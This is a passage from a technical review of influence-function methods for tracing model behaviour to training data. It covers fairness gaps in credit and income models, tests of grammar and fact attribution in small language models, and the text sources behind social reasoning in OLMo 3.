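Step 2 keeps a longer pattern only if deleting the people it covers would remove more of the gap than deleting the larger group covered by the shorter pattern. This can happen when the people the longer pattern leaves out were helping to narrow the gap. The rule keeps descriptions short, but it can discard a pattern whose longer versions would have scored well.

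On the credit data, allowing four conditions produced 13,625 candidate subsets and took 17.5 seconds. Allowing six produced 62,955 and took about 25 minutes. Retraining a neural network on the income data took more than ten seconds per subset. At ten seconds each, testing 13,625 subsets would take about 38 hours.

### What Gopher found

Pradhan and colleagues used three datasets. One classifies 1,000 German bank customers as good or bad credit risks, another predicts whether people in the United States earn more than $50,000 a year, and the third predicts whether New York police will frisk someone they have stopped. These are some of the top patterns for statistical parity:

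| Prediction and groups compared | Training records removed | Share of training data | Share of gap removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk, older and younger people | Women aged 45 or over | 5.0% | 55.2% |
| Credit risk, older and younger people | Men aged 45 or over who had duly repaid all their credit | 6.25% | 35.8% |
| Income, men and women | Men with a bachelor's degree working in the private sector | 7.9% | 12.0% |
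| Frisking, Black and white people | Black people under 25, stopped outdoors, who did not fit a relevant description | 16.9% | 25.6% |

The last column comes from retraining without the records but, as with D3M, the descriptions may not identify what mattered about those records. The older customers in the top credit patterns mostly had good-risk labels, so removing the same number of older people with good labels, regardless of gender, might have reduced the gap just as much. Pradhan and colleagues did not run this control. They also did not report each group's rate of favourable predictions, so the gap may have closed because older people received favourable predictions less often.

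The Gopher paper compares Gopher with a decision tree fitted to the single-example scores. Gopher did better on the credit data, where the tree's best patterns removed about a third of the gap by deleting about 6% of the records. On the police data, the tree's top pattern was slightly better than Gopher's, removing 27% of the gap by deleting 13.2% of the records.

A short description is easy to read, but a small error can reverse its meaning. *Generating Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging using Gopher* (Zhu, Pradhan and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates the system on the same credit data. It reports that changing a group of women under 45 into men aged 45 or over shrinks the gap from 19.6 to 11.4 percentage points, a 42% reduction. The original paper reports the same 42% reduction for changing women aged 45 or over into men under 45. These look like the same experiment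 with the ages reversed, and the papers disagree about which women the explanation describes.

In the income results, "married" was not among the top patterns, although marriage is the most plausible explanation for the gap between men and women. Married people in this dataset often reported their household's income, and more of them were men. Removing all married people, about 47% of the data, eliminated almost the entire gap. Pradhan and colleagues attribute the pattern's absence to the penalty for covering many records. However, their retraining figures imply that removing married people reduced the gap by about 2.1% for each 1% of the data removed, compared with 1.5% for the top pattern. Gopher ranks patterns by their estimated effects, and "married" probably ranked too low because the estimate for such a large deletion was too small.

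### Reweighting and changing records

Removal answers the question of what the gap would be if certain people had not been in the training data. Reweighting asks how much each record should count for the gap to close. Wang, Wu and He (2022), in *FairIF*, choose a weight change εᵢ for every training example. For a single gap D, their method minimises

(D + Σᵢ εᵢcᵢ)² + λ‖ε‖,

where cᵢ is the estimated effect of extra weight on the gap, which is a contrast score up to scaling. The last term keeps the changes small. Many sets of weights could close the estimated gap, and the smallest changes are proportional to the contrast scores, with the sign reversed. FairIF does this for two gaps at once, one in the true positive rate and one in the true negative rate, then retrains with the new weights. It needs group labels only for a validation set.

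On the income data, the average of these two gaps fell from 0.302 to 0.170, while accuracy fell from 69.8% to 69.0%. The method did less for equal opportunity on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, where the gap fell only from 0.220 to 0.218. In a hair-colour task on CelebA, the method gave more weight to blond men and less to blond women, although it had no gender labels for the training photographs. These weights are a way to compensate for an imbalance, so a low weight does not imply that anything is wrong with a photograph.

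Yao and Liu (2023), in *On the Cause of Unfairness*, ask what would happen if a training example had a different label, came from a different group or had a different feature. They treat each change as removing the original example z and adding an altered copy z′. In terms of scores for the gap,

estimated reduction in the gap = score(z) − score(z′).

A label can simply be replaced, but changing someone's gender in the data is harder because other features may depend on it. A generative model therefore learns to map one group's features to the other's, and the original classifier then labels the result. If that classifier is biased, the new label may be biased too.

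Gopher can also make the same change to every record in a subset instead of deleting the subset. For people aged 45 or over who were divorced, separated or widowed, changing their marital status to married removed 13.8% of the income gap, about as much as deleting their records (13.3%). For women who had never married, deleting their records removed 19.1% of the gap, but the best change Gopher found, which was to relabel them as married men, removed only 0.6%.

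Yao and Liu found that changing labels had the largest estimated influence on COMPAS. Changing a label is a bigger intervention than deleting a record, so this result doesn't show that wrong labels were the main cause. In logistic regression, the loss gradient for an example with features x is (q − y)x, where y is the label and q is the predicted probability that y is 1. If y = 1 and q = 0.95, deleting the example removes a gradient of −0.05x, while flipping its label changes the gradient by x, which is twenty times as much.

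### When the labels are biased

Suppose a lender's training data contains 100 men, 60 of them with good-risk labels. It also contains 100 women. Of the 50 who are employees, 30 have good labels. Of the 50 who are self-employed, 30 repaid their loans, but a biased loan officer recorded 25 of those 30 as bad risks, which leaves only 5 good labels. A simple model that predicts the rate of good labels for each gender would give men 0.60 and women 0.35. Several changes would close this gap:

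| Change to the training data | Prediction for women | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Remove the 50 self-employed women | 0.60 | 0 |
| Count each woman with a good label 2.8 times | 0.60 | 0 |
| Correct the 25 wrong labels | 0.60 | 0 |

Gopher's measure would give self-employed women a responsibility of 100%, and retraining without them would confirm it. The gap was caused by what the loan officer wrote about these women, but the measure makes their presence in the data look like the cause. A lender who acted on the explanation would train a model on no self-employed women.

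Now suppose the officer had recorded everything correctly and only 5 of the self-employed women had repaid. The training data would be identical, and changing the same 25 labels would still close the gap. So a high score for changing a label doesn't prove the label is wrong either. To tell the two cases apart, the lender would need evidence outside the training data, such as the original repayment records.

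Yao and Liu had this kind of evidence because they planted the errors themselves. In the income data, they flipped 45% of the low-income labels and 15% of the high-income labels for one gender, and 35% and 55% for the other. This raised the statistical parity gap from 16.1% to 49.6%. The labels their method flagged were wrong much more often than randomly chosen ones, and correcting them reduced the gap.

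They also varied the share of wrong labels in synthetic data, each time changing the labels of the 10% of examples with the highest scores. With clean labels, a gap of 12.4% remained. When 5% to 25% of the labels were wrong, the remaining gap was 0.05% to 6.5%. This suggests that changing labels works better when wrong labels are part of the problem, although the size of the improvement is unclear without knowing the gap before each change.

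### Work from 2025 and 2026

More recent methods still differentiate a fairness measure and multiply by an inverse Hessian. *Soft Weighted Machine Unlearning* (2025) estimates how removing each example would affect a fairness measure, and uses weights so that an example can be partly removed. *IFFair* (2025) estimates each example's influence on the privileged and unprivileged groups separately, then reweights the training data. Like FairIF, both methods reweight examples instead of simply deleting them.

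*Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) develops an estimate of a group's influence that includes interactions between training examples, which adding up individual scores misses. *Groups Don't Move as One* adds that a group's total can hide differences among its members. It also warns against treating influence estimates as definitive evidence about individual examples in sensitive settings. In credit data, each example is a person's record, and a high influence score is not evidence that the record is wrong.

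*Causal Explanations for Disparate Trends* (Blau and Fariha, 2025) presents ExDis, a system that finds subpopulations in which the difference between two groups is especially large or reversed, then looks for factors that cause the difference to grow or shrink. It analyses the data itself and doesn't attribute the behaviour of a trained model. In the lender's data, ExDis could flag self-employed women before anyone trains a classifier. But if the only outcome in the data is what the loan officer recorded, the analysis would inherit the officer's bias.

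## Grammar and facts: testing influence scores where the responsible data are known

Pradhan and colleagues could check Gopher's explanations only by deleting records and retraining, because nobody knew in advance which records had caused the gap. In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues published a test that first established which training sentences had taught a language model something, by training a second model without them. They then tested whether influence scores identified those sentences.

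Grammar tests of influence scores compare two answers instead of two groups of inputs. For example, a model should prefer "The boy hurt himself" to "The boy hurt herself", and the aim is to find the training sentences that cause this preference. The two sentences differ in one word, so there is far less room for confounding than in a comparison of photographs of old men and old women. Results on such pairs are therefore probably close to a best case for contrast scores.

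### Filtering, retraining and scoring

The test has three steps:

1. Choose a property, such as containing a reflexive pronoun, and use a filter to split the training text into sentences that have it and sentences that don't.
2. Train one model on all the sentences and another only on those without the property. Keep the test pairs that the full model gets right and the filtered model gets wrong.
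3. For each of those pairs, rank the training sentences by contrast score and count how many of the top ten have the property.

Without step 2, the test could fault a method for missing sentences that the model never needed.

Sindlinger and colleagues trained models with the GPT-2 architecture on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of public-domain and openly licensed text. The largest had 356 million parameters. They chose four grammatical patterns, and these are the results of step 2 for the largest training set:

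| Pattern | Correct | Incorrect | Full model's accuracy | Filtered model's accuracy | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential "there" | There are few cars | There are all cars | 98.1% | 91.3% | 69 of 1,000 |
| Wh-islands | Which girls ran? | Which ran girls? | 58.7% | 44.5% | 191 of 1,000 |
| Negative polarity items | I'm not playing anymore | I'm playing anymore | 86.0% | 54.0% | 33 of 100 |
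| Reflexives | The boy hurt himself | The boy hurt herself | 75.0% | 49.9% | 354 of 1,000 |

Negative polarity items are words, such as "anymore" and "ever", that normally need a negation or a question nearby. The wh-island pairs test whether the model keeps a question word next to its noun.

Filtering made little difference to existential "there", perhaps because the filter missed some of the sentences it should have caught. In a check by hand, it caught only 78% of them. For wh-islands it caught 62%, and 38% of the sentences it flagged didn't have the pattern.

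For facts, the property is a single fact, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. Sindlinger and colleagues had the model rank a list of possible answers and counted it as knowing a fact only if the right answer came first under three different wordings. Only 601 of the 7,731 facts in their benchmark named two entities that appeared together in at least ten sentences of the training text, so they trained another model on Wikipedia, where 3,221 facts did. For each fact that a full model knew, they deleted every sentence naming both entities. If an entity had fewer than 30,000 mentions, they also deleted the sentences that named it without the other.

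The full Wikipedia model knew 659 of the 3,221 facts, and the filtered model still knew most of those (398). It may have relied on general tendencies, such as a preference for frequently mentioned countries, or on wordings that the filter missed. This left 261 facts from Wikipedia for step 3, and only 52 from the other corpus.

### The contrast score and its origin

For each training sentence, Sindlinger and colleagues subtract its score for the incorrect sentence from its score for the correct one. Ladhak and colleagues had done the same in their work on faulty summaries, where they also ran a test on planted errors.

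Ladhak and colleagues chose four pairs of place names. When the first name of a pair appeared in both a news article and its summary, they replaced it in the summary with the second name half the time. They changed England to China in 2,383 training summaries, about 1.2% of the data. In one altered summary, China reached the quarter-finals of the Women's World Cup.

For each pair, they took five summaries in which the trained model had repeated the planted error, and put the right name back. They then made two copies of the model. One copy took three training steps on the corrected summaries, and the other took three steps on the wrong ones. The score of a training example was

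score(z) = loss on z after training on the corrections − loss on z after training on the errors.

An altered summary about "China" gets a high score because it becomes harder to predict for a copy of the model trained to write "England" and easier for a copy trained to write "China". The predictability of an ordinary football report should change by about the same amount in both copies, so its score stays near zero. Finally, they trained a classifier to tell the 500 highest-scoring examples from the 500 lowest, and used it to rank the whole training set.

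They scored the rankings by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every altered example ranks above every unaltered one. A random ranking would score about 0.01. Their method averaged 0.93 over the four name pairs, compared with 0.13 for word matching and 0.03 for TracIn.

For the pair in which London became Belfast, the full method scored 0.96. It scored 0.86 without the classifier, and 0.18 without both the classifier and the subtraction. Adding both to TracIn raised TracIn's score from 0.02 to 0.87. Most of the gain on this task therefore came from the subtraction. The task suited the subtraction well because each error differed from its correction only in the planted name.

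The method also worked on naturally occurring errors. In a dataset of restaurant descriptions, it used only five corrected examples to find training examples whose removal cut the rate of errors in meaning from 6.1% to 2.8%. Removing the same number of examples selected with TracIn cut the rate to 5.1%.

### TrackStar and BM25

Sindlinger and colleagues compared three influence methods. GradSim is the cosine between two gradients, and K-FAC is the simpler relative of EK-FAC. The third, TrackStar, comes from *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, which used it to search 160 billion tokens of training text for an 8-billion-parameter model. TrackStar processes the gradient of every training example and every query in four steps:

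1. Divide each entry by the typical size of that parameter's gradient, so that a few extreme parameters don't dominate.
2. Shorten the result by random projection, as TRAK does.
3. Multiply by R^(−1/2), where R = λR_query + (1 − λ)R_train. The two matrices record the directions in which query gradients and training gradients are usually large.
4. Divide by the length of the result, so that the dot product of two processed gradients is a cosine.

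Step 3 deals with confounding from the query template. If every query has the form "Carleton College is located in the following country", training text that resembles the template can rank high whatever college or country it mentions. Including R_query reduces the weight of directions that all the queries share. Subtracting the score for a wrong answer has a similar effect, because both answers follow the same template. Sindlinger and colleagues left out step 1.

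The baseline was BM25, a search formula that scores a sentence by the words it shares with the query. Rare words count for more, and word order doesn't matter. BM25 uses no information about the model, so it returns the same sentences whatever the model has learned.

These are the average shares of the top ten that had the target property, for the largest training set:

| Pattern | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
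|---|---|---|---|
| Existential "there" | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Negative polarity items | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Wh-islands | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Reflexives | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

For facts, the best results were 35% on the mixed corpus and 26% on Wikipedia, with TrackStar slightly ahead of K-FAC. Both results are low but far above chance. The sentences deleted for all the facts together made up only 1.2% of the Wikipedia corpus, so those about any one fact were very rare.

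BM25 scored 100% on reflexives, more than three times K-FAC's score. It roughly matched K-FAC on wh-islands and did worse than the best influence method on the other two patterns and on facts. The perfect score on reflexives follows from the design of the test. Subtraction cancels every word the two test sentences share, which leaves "himself" against "herself". BM25 therefore returns sentences containing "himself", and the filter had identified reflexive sentences by looking for such words.

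For negative polarity items, the word left over is often "not", which also appears in many sentences without "anymore" or "ever". For facts, only the answer is left over, so comparing "Paris is in France" with "Paris is in Germany" finds sentences about France, whether or not they mention Paris. The wh-island result is harder to explain, because the two sentences in the example above contain the same words in a different order, and BM25 should give them equal scores.

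BM25 is therefore a useful first check when comparing two classes. If this keyword search finds the same training examples as an influence method, the influence method wasn't needed to find them, and its scores may reflect vocabulary.

### When the correct sentence alone was enough

Computing a contrast requires a suitable wrong answer, which users often don't have. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore also ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence alone. For existential "there", wh-islands and facts, this worked nearly as well as the contrast. For reflexives and negative polarity items, ranking by either the correct or the wrong sentence alone found far fewer of the filtered sentences than the contrast did.

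A plausible reason is that many sentences about boys and injuries support "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself" equally. Subtracting one sentence's scores from the other's removes this shared support. A user could not have told from the scores for the correct sentence alone that they were misleading for reflexives and reliable for existential "there". With two classes of inputs, a researcher has both sets of scores and can compare the contrast ranking with the ranking for each class. If the contrast ranking closely follows one of them, that class is determining the result.

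Sindlinger and colleagues also averaged the contrast over all the filtered sentences, and the average was usually higher than for the rest of the corpus. Reflexives were an exception for both GradSim and K-FAC, although K-FAC's top ten contained many reflexives. The exception may be due to the many filtered sentences with "herself", which push the model towards the wrong answer when the right one is "himself". A model needs sentences with each word to learn the distinction, but their contrast scores have opposite signs and cancel in the average. The same could happen with a group of photographs or prompts, so an average contrast near zero doesn't show that the group is irrelevant to how the model separates two classes.

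### Errors or indirect evidence?

The sentences that didn't match the filter may be mistakes, or they may have taught the model in a less obvious way. For the Wikipedia facts, 19% of the sentences in K-FAC's top ten named both entities and 66% named only one. About 22% had no finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these fragments to normalisation, which gives a single name more weight in a short text. That would make them partly a product of the scoring method. Smaller shares contained a phrase such as "capital of" with a different country or with no entity.

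The sentences naming one entity are harder to dismiss. Sindlinger and colleagues deleted many of them before training the filtered model, because earlier research had found that deleting only joint mentions does not fully suppress a fact. Since they deleted sentences of both kinds, their retraining can't show which kind the model had learned from. They counted only joint mentions as correct retrievals, so 26% may understate how much of the responsible text the scores found.

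*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing* also found a difference between passages that state a fact and passages that influence a prediction. BM25 was better than TrackStar at finding passages that stated the fact. But when the researchers trained the finished model for one more step on each retrieved passage, the passages TrackStar retrieved raised the probability of the right answer more. Many of these only strengthened the model's expectations about common names or types of relation. In larger models, and with more training, the influential passages were more likely to state the fact.

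A training sentence about France that never mentions Paris can make the model more likely to answer "France" for any city. The sentence then helps cause the preference for France over Germany, but it doesn't explain why the model associates Paris with France. Computing the same contrast for Warsaw and subtracting it would separate the two effects, since a general shift toward "France" would appear in both contrasts.

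For grammar, most of the non-matching sentences had some relevant feature. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" has a pronoun that agrees with "boy", and some sentences retrieved for negative polarity items contained a negation but no polarity item. But pronouns and negations are common in ordinary text, and the analysis did not check whether they were more common in the retrieved sentences than in randomly chosen ones. Even the matching sentences may reflect vocabulary more than grammar, since 96% of those retrieved for reflexives contained the same pronoun as the test sentence.

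Deleting the non-matching sentences and retraining tests more directly whether they matter. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this for 15 grammatical patterns in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*. They trained five small models on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each pattern, they scored every sentence with EK-FAC, set aside those a filter recognised as examples of the pattern, and took the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus.

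They then retrained each model without those 60,000 sentences, from the same starting weights and with the same data order. As a control, they deleted 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency. Deleting the influential sentences lowered accuracy more than the control did for all 15 patterns in all five models. The difference ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12, on test pairs not used in the scoring. Deleting sentences chosen by BM25 had a smaller effect. Deleting the influential sentences for one pattern lowered accuracy on another by a median of only 0.3 points, so they were not just generally useful text.

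This is good evidence that models can learn the pattern from sentences outside the filter, although it applies to the 60,000 as a group and some of them may be irrelevant. The losses were also largest for patterns the models had barely learned. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that in those cases, deletion may only have shifted preferences tied to the test sentences' templates.

Whether evidence counts as indirect also depends on the filter. One of their patterns involves a reflexive whose subject contains a relative clause, as in "patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves". They classed "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" as indirect evidence because it has no relative clause, but Sindlinger and colleagues, who filtered by pronoun, would have counted it as a direct match. Similarly, a photograph of a young woman labelled "young" is indirect evidence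 if it makes a classifier worse at recognising old women, but it would count as an error in a test that accepts only photographs of old women.

### How far to trust the numbers

Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model once, so chance differences between runs affected which test pairs passed step 2. With the largest training set, 354 reflexive pairs went from right to wrong after filtering, and 103 went from wrong to right. If chance flips pairs equally often in each direction, about 100 of the 354 may have changed by chance rather than because of the missing sentences.

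The problem is much worse for the smallest training set. With that set, 276 pairs went from right to wrong and 312 went from wrong to right, so the filtered model was slightly more accurate than the full one. Yet the influence methods retrieved reflexive sentences more reliably for small training sets than for large ones. A high score on the smallest set therefore doesn't show that the method found where the model learned the pattern, because there is no sign that the model learned it from those sentences.

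Sindlinger and colleagues compared precision on the pairs that the full model had learned from the filtered data with precision on the other pairs. Precision was higher for the learned pairs under nearly every definition of "learned" they tried, which links the scores to what the model acquired and not just to how the test sentences are worded. The difference was small for reflexives and wh-islands.

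The results also depended on how a model's preferred sentence was determined. Summing the tokens' log-probabilities favours sentences with fewer tokens, and the models' vocabulary splits "himself" into two tokens but keeps the other reflexives whole. Adjusting for length reduced the reflexive pairs from 354 to 222 and raised K-FAC's precision from 30% to 46%. For negative polarity items, it reduced the pairs from 33 to 8, and K-FAC's precision fell from 51% to 28%. The order of the three methods didn't change, so their ranking is more reliable than any single percentage.

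The models were also small by current standards, and the methods searched a sample of about five million sentences instead of the full corpus. The factual results are the least certain because only 52 and 261 facts were usable.

### Retrieving examples of the same class

Filtering a corpus and training new models takes a lot of compute, so many researchers use tests that need less. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) proposed two that need no retraining. The identical class test checks whether the top-ranked training example has the label that the model predicted for the test example. The identical subclass test first merges several labels at random into two. If cats and trucks share a merged label, the top-ranked example for a cat should still be another cat.

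They intended these as minimum requirements for an explanation that users would find plausible. The cosine between gradients passed the class test 99.6% of the time, averaged over their experiments, while ordinary influence functions passed 37.2%. It would be a mistake to conclude that the cosine is better at finding causes. For logistic regression, it has the form

cosine = cos(r, r′) × cos(x, x′),

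where x and x′ are the features of the two examples. The vector r contains the predicted probabilities, minus 1 for the correct label. Suppose there are two labels. An example with the first label, predicted with probability 0.9, has r = (−0.1, 0.1). An example with the second label, predicted with probability 0.7, has r = (0.3, −0.3). The cosine between these vectors is −1, and between two examples with the same label it is always 1. As with Koh and Liang's handwritten digits, if the features are never negative, the sign of the score then depends only on whether the labels match. The cosine can therefore pass the class test even for a model with random weights.

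Influence functions did badly because they ranked the same few outliers first for many test examples. The class test would also penalise a method for finding, as Koh and Liang did, that certain photographs of dogs helped a network recognise a fish.

A method can pass the subclass test by matching similar images, but not by matching the merged labels alone. The gradient cosine succeeded 75% of the time, and comparing the network's activations across all its layers succeeded 74% of the time. On some datasets, however, the activation comparison gave much the same ranking when Hanawa and colleagues replaced the trained network with a random one.

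These tests can therefore expose a method that returns the same few outliers for every input, but they reveal little about a difference between classes. For example, when a classifier fails on old women, returning people labelled "old" doesn't separate old women from old men. Returning other old women does, but a method that matches faces by gender would return them even if the classifier ignored gender.

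### Testing methods on practical tasks

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared how well attribution methods choose training data, trace facts, and find harmful examples. No method was best on all three tasks, and simple baselines often did as well or better. On a test of general knowledge, Llama 3 8B reached 60.2% accuracy after fine-tuning on randomly selected data and 60.0% with data chosen by LESS, a method based on gradient similarity. A baseline that compares the model's activations gave 62.4% with about half the compute.

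In Jiao and colleagues' experiments on facts, whether BM25 or LESS did better depended on the benchmark. On an older one, BM25 placed 78% of the supporting sentences in its top 50 for Pythia-1B, and LESS placed 17%. Those sentences share many words with the questions. Jiao and colleagues then built a version in which they replaced some answers in the training data, such as Microsoft with Google, so that matching words was less useful. On that version, LESS found 50% and BM25 found 31%.

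When the methods were tested by retraining on the older benchmark, LESS did better than BM25. The model answered 49% of the questions correctly after the ten examples that BM25 ranked highest were removed, and 37% after LESS's top ten were removed. LESS was better at finding examples the model depended on, even though it was worse at finding sentences that stated the facts. A retrieval score can therefore rank methods in the wrong order if the aim is to explain behaviour.

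The test with harmful examples comes closest to a comparison between classes. Jiao and colleagues hid fewer than 100 unsafe conversations among 10,000 harmless ones and scored every conversation for its influence on similar unsafe ones. In a harder version, they added conversations in which the assistant refused a harmful request. These refusals resemble the unsafe conversations in topic and style but teach the opposite behaviour.

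These scores use the same precision-recall measure as the test with planted place names. With Llama 3.1 8B, the score for LESS fell from 0.63 to 0.37 when the refusals were present, and the score for comparing activations fell from 0.99 to 0.59. The score for WildGuard, a language model trained to recognise unsafe content, barely changed (0.83 to 0.82). The attribution methods ranked many of the refusals as if they were unsafe.

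They scored each conversation only against unsafe examples, which is like ranking sentences by "The boy hurt himself" alone. Subtracting the score for a refusal of the same request might cancel the shared topic and style, as subtraction did for reflexives. The benchmark didn't include that comparison, but its harder version would be a good test because the two kinds of conversation are otherwise so similar.

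## Social and scientific reasoning: which kinds of text support each

Reasoning about people and reasoning about science differ in far more ways than "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself" do, and no filter can pick out the sentences that teach either one. In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) therefore asked more broadly which kinds of text support each ability. The first version of their paper was titled *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*

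A Georgia Tech team studied the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). According to Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack to trace social reasoning* (2026), OLMo 3 is one of the few models with public pretraining text, the general text a model learns from before any fine-tuning. OLMo 3's pretraining text contains about 1.26 billion documents, not counting duplicates.

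### Averaging over 576 kinds of text

Earlier work scored documents one at a time. Ruis, Mozes and Bae (2024) found in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* that models relied on mostly different documents for each factual question, but that a document often had a similar influence on different reasoning questions of the same type. If many documents each contribute a little to reasoning, we learn little about where the ability comes from by examining only the top-ranked few.

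Matlin and colleagues also considered single-document scores too noisy to interpret. The scores depend on rough approximations and ignore interactions between documents. If the errors are independent, averaging over 10,000 documents makes the error a hundred times smaller than that of a single score. Averaging doesn't remove errors that all the documents in a group share, and it still ignores interactions.

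To group the documents, they used WebOrganizer, a pair of classifiers that give each web page one of 24 topics and one of 24 formats. Each combination, such as Social Life × Q&A Forum, is a bin, which makes 576 bins. These groups existed before anyone computed a score, so the researchers couldn't choose them to fit the results. They sampled 10,000 documents from each bin, or all of them in the 17 bins that had fewer. For each benchmark and bin,

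bin score = average of s(j, q) over all documents j in the bin and all questions q in the benchmark,

where s(j, q) is a score from TrackStar, which found only some of the relevant sentences in the tests on grammar and facts. Because the bin score is an average, a bin doesn't score higher for containing more documents. The document gradients came from the model before fine-tuning. The question gradients came from OLMo 3 Instruct, a fine-tuned version that *Olmo 3* (2025) presents as a model for everyday requests.

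Finally, they standardised each benchmark's 576 scores by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. A score of 2 means a bin is two standard deviations above the average bin. A negative score means only that the bin supports the benchmark less than the average bin. It can't show that the text makes the model worse, although Matlin and colleagues describe such bins as suppressive. As with cosines, the difference between two standardised scores doesn't estimate an effect on the gap between two benchmarks.

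### Separating the subject from the type of ability

A comparison between a test of social reasoning and a test of scientific knowledge would confound the subject with the type of ability. Matlin and colleagues used a two-by-two factorial design, which includes every combination of the two. SocialIQA asks about people's motives and reactions in everyday situations, and ARC-Challenge asks school science questions that take some reasoning. The knowledge tests are the social-science and STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) parts of MMLU, a large exam-style benchmark. These are the standardised scores of one bin, Literature × Customer Support, for each test:

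| | Reasoning | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Social | SocialIQA: 16.00 | MMLU Social Sciences: −7.31 |
| STEM | ARC-Challenge: −1.92 | MMLU STEM: −5.75 |

Across the four tests, the effect of the subject depends on the type of ability. The bin scores 17.9 higher for the social test than for the STEM test when both test reasoning, but 1.6 lower when both test knowledge. Within STEM, it scores 3.8 higher for reasoning than for knowledge. These results fit Ai2's observation that conversational writing had more influence on both reasoning tests than on the knowledge tests. Comparing only SocialIQA with MMLU STEM would show a difference of 21.8, but not whether it came from the subject or the type of ability.

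The full profiles, which contain all 576 scores for each test, show a similar pattern. SocialIQA's profile has a correlation of 0.06 with that of MMLU Social Sciences, 0.09 with MMLU STEM and 0.22 with ARC-Challenge. Matlin and colleagues report correlations of 0.76 to 0.86 among the other three. SocialIQA therefore doesn't resemble the social-science test, as it should if the subject determined which text helps, or ARC-Challenge, as it should if the type of ability did. ARC-Challenge instead resembles the knowledge tests.

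The three similar tests drew their strongest support from documentation, such as technical manuals and software guides. Its average score was between 2.0 and 2.4 for these tests and only 0.4 for SocialIQA, where customer support came first with 1.1. By topic, these were the largest differences within each pair:

| Pair | Topics favouring the social test | Topics favouring the STEM test |
|---|---|---|
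| Reasoning | Literature (0.91), Education & Jobs (0.48), Sports & Fitness (0.41) | Travel (0.67), Science & Technology (0.66), Software Development (0.56) |
| Knowledge | Crime & Law (0.46), Politics (0.38), Fashion & Beauty (0.34) | Software Development (0.63), Hardware (0.38), Science & Technology (0.31) |

The largest difference was 0.91 for reasoning and 0.63 for knowledge. Matlin and colleagues conclude that social and STEM tests differ more sharply for reasoning than for knowledge.

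### How much depends on one bin

To check that SocialIQA differs from the other three tests, Matlin and colleagues resampled the bins 10,000 times. The average correlation among those three tests exceeded SocialIQA's average correlation with them by 0.52, with a 95% interval of 0.23 to 0.76. They argue that this result does not depend on any single bin.

However, the Literature × Customer Support bin has a very large effect. The squares of the 576 standardised scores add up to 576, and this bin's score of 16 contributes 256, or 44% of the variance in SocialIQA's profile. Leaving it out would raise SocialIQA's correlations with the other tests to between 0.35 and 0.37, so SocialIQA would still stand out, but less.

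The size of the margin is uncertain because the first version of the paper gives inconsistent correlations for the other three tests. The main text gives 0.76 to 0.86, but two captions give 0.53 to 0.86. The margin of 0.52 implies an average of about 0.64, which fits the captions better.

The topic differences depend on this bin even more. A topic's score is the average over its 24 formats, so the bin alone contributes 17.9 / 24, or 0.75, of the 0.91 difference for Literature. The average difference over the other 23 formats is 0.17. Without the bin, the largest topic difference for reasoning would be 0.67, hardly more than the 0.63 for knowledge. The correlations are therefore better evidence than the topic differences that the contrast is sharper.

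It is also a strange bin to depend on. Matlin and colleagues describe its contents as short questions and answers of the kind found in book clubs, which is not what "customer support" suggests. Only about 34,000 of the 1.1 billion documents they classified, or 0.003%, belong to it, so labelling errors could make up much of it. If the classifiers mistook one in a thousand of the corpus's 10.7 million creative writing documents under Literature for customer support, those documents would fill almost a third of the bin.

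Sampling equally from every bin shows which text has the most influence per document, but that text may not have contributed most to the model. When the researchers weighted each bin by its share of the corpus, technical and tutorial text made the largest positive contributions to SocialIQA.

### Question format, length and vocabulary

Matlin and colleagues attribute the sharper contrast to what the tests require. Knowledge questions involve recalling facts about a subject, while reasoning questions require a model to use those facts, and doing so may depend on text more specific to the subject.

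Question format could also explain why the contrast between social and scientific subjects looks sharper for reasoning than for knowledge. The two knowledge tests come from the same benchmark and share its exam style, so they differ in little except subject. The two reasoning tests come from different benchmarks and differ in style as well as subject. SocialIQA questions are about people in small everyday scenes, while ARC-Challenge uses science exam questions. Because the factorial design has only one benchmark in each cell, it can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of question style.

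Several benchmarks in each cell would help separate an ability from the style of one test. Matlin and colleagues computed scores for other social tests, including ones on social bias, negotiation and understanding other people's beliefs. Documentation, legal notices, structured data and academic writing supported these tests most consistently, and much of this text also supported ARC-Challenge and MMLU STEM. SocialIQA's profile may therefore reflect that particular test more than social reasoning in general. However, Literature × Customer Support scored above average on all six of the additional tests that Matlin and colleagues considered most reliable.

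Length is another possible confounder. Documents average 245 words in Literature × Customer Support and 5,738 in Industrial × Documentation, the top bin for the other three tests. TrackStar's normalisation doesn't rule out an effect of length, since Sindlinger and colleagues attributed the short fragments among their top results to normalisation.

Vocabulary also differs. Literature × Customer Support has 33 second-person pronouns per 1,000 words, compared with 11 in the whole sample and 0.6 in Industrial × Documentation. Literature × Customer Support could score highly because its wording resembles SocialIQA's questions, and not because a model learns about people from it. The wording of social questions can affect how well models answer them. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that stating a character's beliefs explicitly made models worse at reasoning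 about false beliefs. Matlin and colleagues measured vocabulary to describe the bins but did not adjust the scores for it. They could compare conversational and technical documents of similar length and pronoun use to see whether the contrast remains.

### Making the model forget influential text

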